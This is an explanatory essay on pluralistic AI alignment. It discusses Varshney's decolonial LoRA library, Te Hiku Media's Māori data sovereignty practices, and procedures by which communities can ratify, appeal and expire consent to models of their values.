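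*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related areas. Only 29 both stated which version they were pursuing and tested it against the views of an identifiable population. Four of these tested Overton models, all on whole populations. The review found no qualifying work on whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a smaller group. That test would show whether a model had captured disagreement among the herders.

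A related design gives each community its own language model and has another model combine their answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. For an absent population, building a model that represents it well is the main problem, and this design assumes that problem is already solved.

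A community can also use a local model without merging it with anyone else's. Jacaranda Health made UlizaLlama for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 further, first on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili and then on answering questions about health and farming. A local model prevents a distant majority from outvoting the community, but the community's own members may still disagree. It also doesn't help with decisions that two communities share, such as how to divide a relief budget.

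Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that all these methods can leave people without a say over the categories. In one project on public spaces, participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between images. A model trained on majority votes, which selected one preferred image per pair, did better than the original in tests. But many participants had given neutral answers, which might have meant that a picture can't show whether a street is safe. Mushkani wants affected people to be able to challenge the criteria and the method of combining answers, as well as the results.

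### Varshney's decolonial proposal

Kush Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM, has proposed a system in which communities supply the norms. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) argues that companies act like colonial powers when they treat their own ethics as universally correct. According to the paper, companies keep their models closed, so communities can't change the models' values. They also start from Western moral philosophy and accept values only as explicit instructions, whereas many traditions teach morality through stories, dance or ritual.

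Varshney sets four requirements. Developers should be able to adjust a model to their users' norms. Values should come from the communities where the model will operate, and they should not have to take the form of commandments. Communities must also be able to afford the technology. He illustrates the last point with a story from the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, in which a tribal boy, Ekalavya, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of a royal teacher. The teacher demands the boy's thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. Similarly, a community can't use a free model if it can't afford to run it.

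For context-specific norms, Varshney draws on a distinction in Hindu thought. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* covers common principles such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is what is right for a particular person in a particular situation, so a doctor who believes in honesty may still lie to spare a patient a shock.

His reference architecture starts with an open language model. Communities supply their values in whatever form they normally use, and engineers turn these into training data for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of adjustments and leaves the original model unchanged. A public library stores the adjustments so that people can revise them. When a request arrives, a program called an orchestrator applies one or more sets of adjustments based on the request and a description of the social context.

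Much of this had not yet been built. Researchers had tested such an orchestrator in earlier AI systems but not with language models. Varshney also says that many questions remain about how to extract values from stories and metaphors, and that no benchmarks exist for harms specific to one context.

A critic would probably ask who admits a norm to the library. Suppose a village's upper-caste elders submit adjustments under which people should respect the duties of their station. Dalits, who rank below every caste in the traditional hierarchy, might regard those duties as the source of their oppression. They could submit their own adjustments, but the orchestrator would still have to choose between the two sets. Its choice would depend on whether somebody had described the context as "a Hindu village" or as "a village where Dalits may not use the well".

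Varshney knows that critics consider his picture of a tolerant Hinduism idealised, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. He cites the reply that caste and gender oppression can be separated from the tradition. He also wants communities to debate and revise norms, and wants open-source projects to reduce gatekeeping. But his architecture doesn't say who may reject or remove a norm, or how a person can object when the orchestrator applies the wrong one. Without such rules, the library would probably favour whoever had the time and skill to contribute.

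### Ratification, appeal and expiry

According to Salkin, a representative has a duty to consult the group and accept its criticism. For a model, this requires procedures that work even when the developer would prefer to ignore the result. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, in which people can speak, from stronger powers, such as the right to make a particular decision, to pause or veto a release, or to appeal to a named person who must reply. In a binding review, the project can't go ahead until the review is complete.

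Ratification means that members approve what a developer proposes to say for them before anyone relies on it. The herders should see the model's actual answers, in their own language, and vote separately on whether the answers describe them accurately and whether the agency may use those answers for a stated purpose. They might agree that the answers are accurate but still refuse to let the agency use them. Silence shouldn't count as approval, because people may not have heard about the vote.

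Appeals deal with mistakes that appear later. A herder should be able to challenge both a single answer and the categories behind it, such as a form that lists "cash" and "feed" but not "help moving the animals". According to the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*, New Zealand's Human Rights Commission wants people to know who is accountable for an AI system and how to seek a remedy. An appeal system that requires good English and an internet connection would exclude many of the people it is for.

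Approval should also have an expiry date. The herders might permit the model's use for one dry season, after which the agency would have to ask again. Certain events, such as the closure of a market, could end the permission early. Without an expiry date, the group has to notice that the model has become outdated and persuade somebody to withdraw it.

The developer should publish how uncertain the answers are and whether the uncertainty could change a decision. In the drought example, feed stays ahead only while fewer than 20 of the 40 herders prefer cash to water. At 20, the two options tie at 140 points. If the developer guessed that preference, it should say that the recommendation depends on the guess. The agency would then know which question to ask the herders first, which it couldn't learn from an overall accuracy score.

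To respect a group's refusal to have its values modelled, a developer has to limit what the system does as well as delete the group's data. If the herders refuse and the developer only deletes their data, training will use only the townspeople's rankings, and the model will recommend cash for everyone. The herders would lose their influence over the system while remaining subject to it. The developer could, for example, have the system give no recommendation on relief for herders and refer the agency to an organisation the herders trust.

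### Data control and Te Hiku Media

A group can enforce a refusal more easily if it controls the data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to promote such control. The principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use. Those who hold the data should be able to show how they support the people's self-determination, and put the people's rights and well-being first at every stage. The principles respond to an open-data movement that wanted data to be easy to find and reuse but said little about who would benefit.

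Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation in northern New Zealand, shows how such control can work. It belongs to five Māori tribes, or iwi. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) reports that elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that led the organisation to take up digital technology to keep the Māori language of the Far North alive. It later digitised its archive and built software to transcribe the recordings, because transcribing them by hand was slow.

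The archive holds about 1,000 hours of speech, contributed with full consent, according to the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff. Cleary's *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (2024) reports that the software transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, better than similar attempts by large technology companies. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that Te Hiku trains its models on its own computer.

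Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence requires any benefit to go back to the people the data came from. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains that anyone who wants to connect to its language tools must sign a legally binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data. Te Hiku also accepts conditions from others. When it used recordings held by the national broadcaster, RNZ, the terms ruled out any reuse the parties had not agreed to and required a review of how well the tools handled dialects.

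This is much less open than Varshney's library. Te Hiku argues in its licence that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open-source technology, so releasing their data would let others colonise them digitally. Varshney shares the worry about cost, but he still expects communities to publish their adjustments. A community could instead keep its adjustments in a private library and decide who may use them. Separate adjustments would also make withdrawal easier, since a developer can remove them without retraining the whole model, whereas deleting recordings from an archive doesn't erase what a model has already learned from them.

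Newer projects try to extend this control. Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) describes a specification with 80 mandatory requirements. Karaitiana Taiuru led its development. The specification sorts data into three classes. Developers may use *noa* data, but they must consult the guardians of *tapu* data before using it. *Rāhui* data is too sacred for any AI system and must stay offline. Māori can take their data elsewhere if a system proves biased against them. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) describes a network that leaves the decryption keys with the group that supplied the data, so the storage provider can't read it.

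Legal protection remains weak. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. A licence doesn't bind a company that copies public broadcasts without signing it. The country's sign language board objects to this kind of copying in Te Ao Māori News' *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (2026), saying that appearing in public isn't consent to AI training and calling for Deaf people to take part in development.

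Te Hiku's success is good evidence that a community can restrict access to its data and still build a useful system. It doesn't show that a community can ratify a model of its values. A speaker can check a transcript against the recording, but members may disagree about whether a model correctly describes what they want.

### Cost, factions and harmful values

These procedures are expensive. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports that the government awarded Te Hiku that sum. It also covers New Zealand English and Pacific languages, so it isn't the cost of consent alone, but few communities could raise a similar amount. Sharing tools would help them. Te Ao Māori News (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waikato designed a synthetic voice in one regional dialect as a template for other iwi, with unrestricted funding from Google.

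Participation also takes up the group's time. Mushkani warns against unpaid work and endless consultation, and recommends paying people and limiting what they have to decide. A developer can reasonably seek less participation for a model that suggests interview questions than for one that helps allocate famine relief. If proper ratification would be too burdensome for a high-stakes use, the agency should meet some herders instead.

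Another objection is that "the group" may mean its most powerful faction. Control by Māori as a whole could still harm a particular iwi, since each has its own dialect. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), the author Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes complains that big technology companies reduce these dialects to one standard Māori. She also wants young people to take part in decisions about AI, which a council of elders wouldn't guarantee.

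In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu (2026) would give more authority to the people most exposed to a system's harms than to those who share a cultural label. Among the herders, a woman who walks for water each day might then count for more than a livestock trader who lives in town. This is a sensible correction, but somebody still has to judge who is most exposed, and Zhang and Lu offer the idea more as a tool for critique than as a design. A developer could at least record votes separately for women, young people and poorer households, and publish a dissenting statement from any group that voted no.

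A group may also approve values that harm other people. Suppose the herders' council approves a model that tells women who ask about land rights to consult their husbands. An accurate description of the council's views should include this one, but the developer doesn't have to build a system that acts on it. Varshney's common principle of not harming others doesn't settle such cases by itself, because the council could claim that its context justifies the rule.

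Mushkani accepts that a system should not implement some values, including those that deny other people equal standing. But outsiders have often used a group's worst practices as a reason to take over all its decisions. Mushkani therefore asks whoever excludes a value to name it publicly, explain which right or safety concern justifies the exclusion, preserve the dissent where this is safe, and allow an appeal. The developer could refuse the rule about land rights and still follow the council's advice on wells. Women in the community would need their own route of appeal, because they might want to complain about the council that ratified the model.
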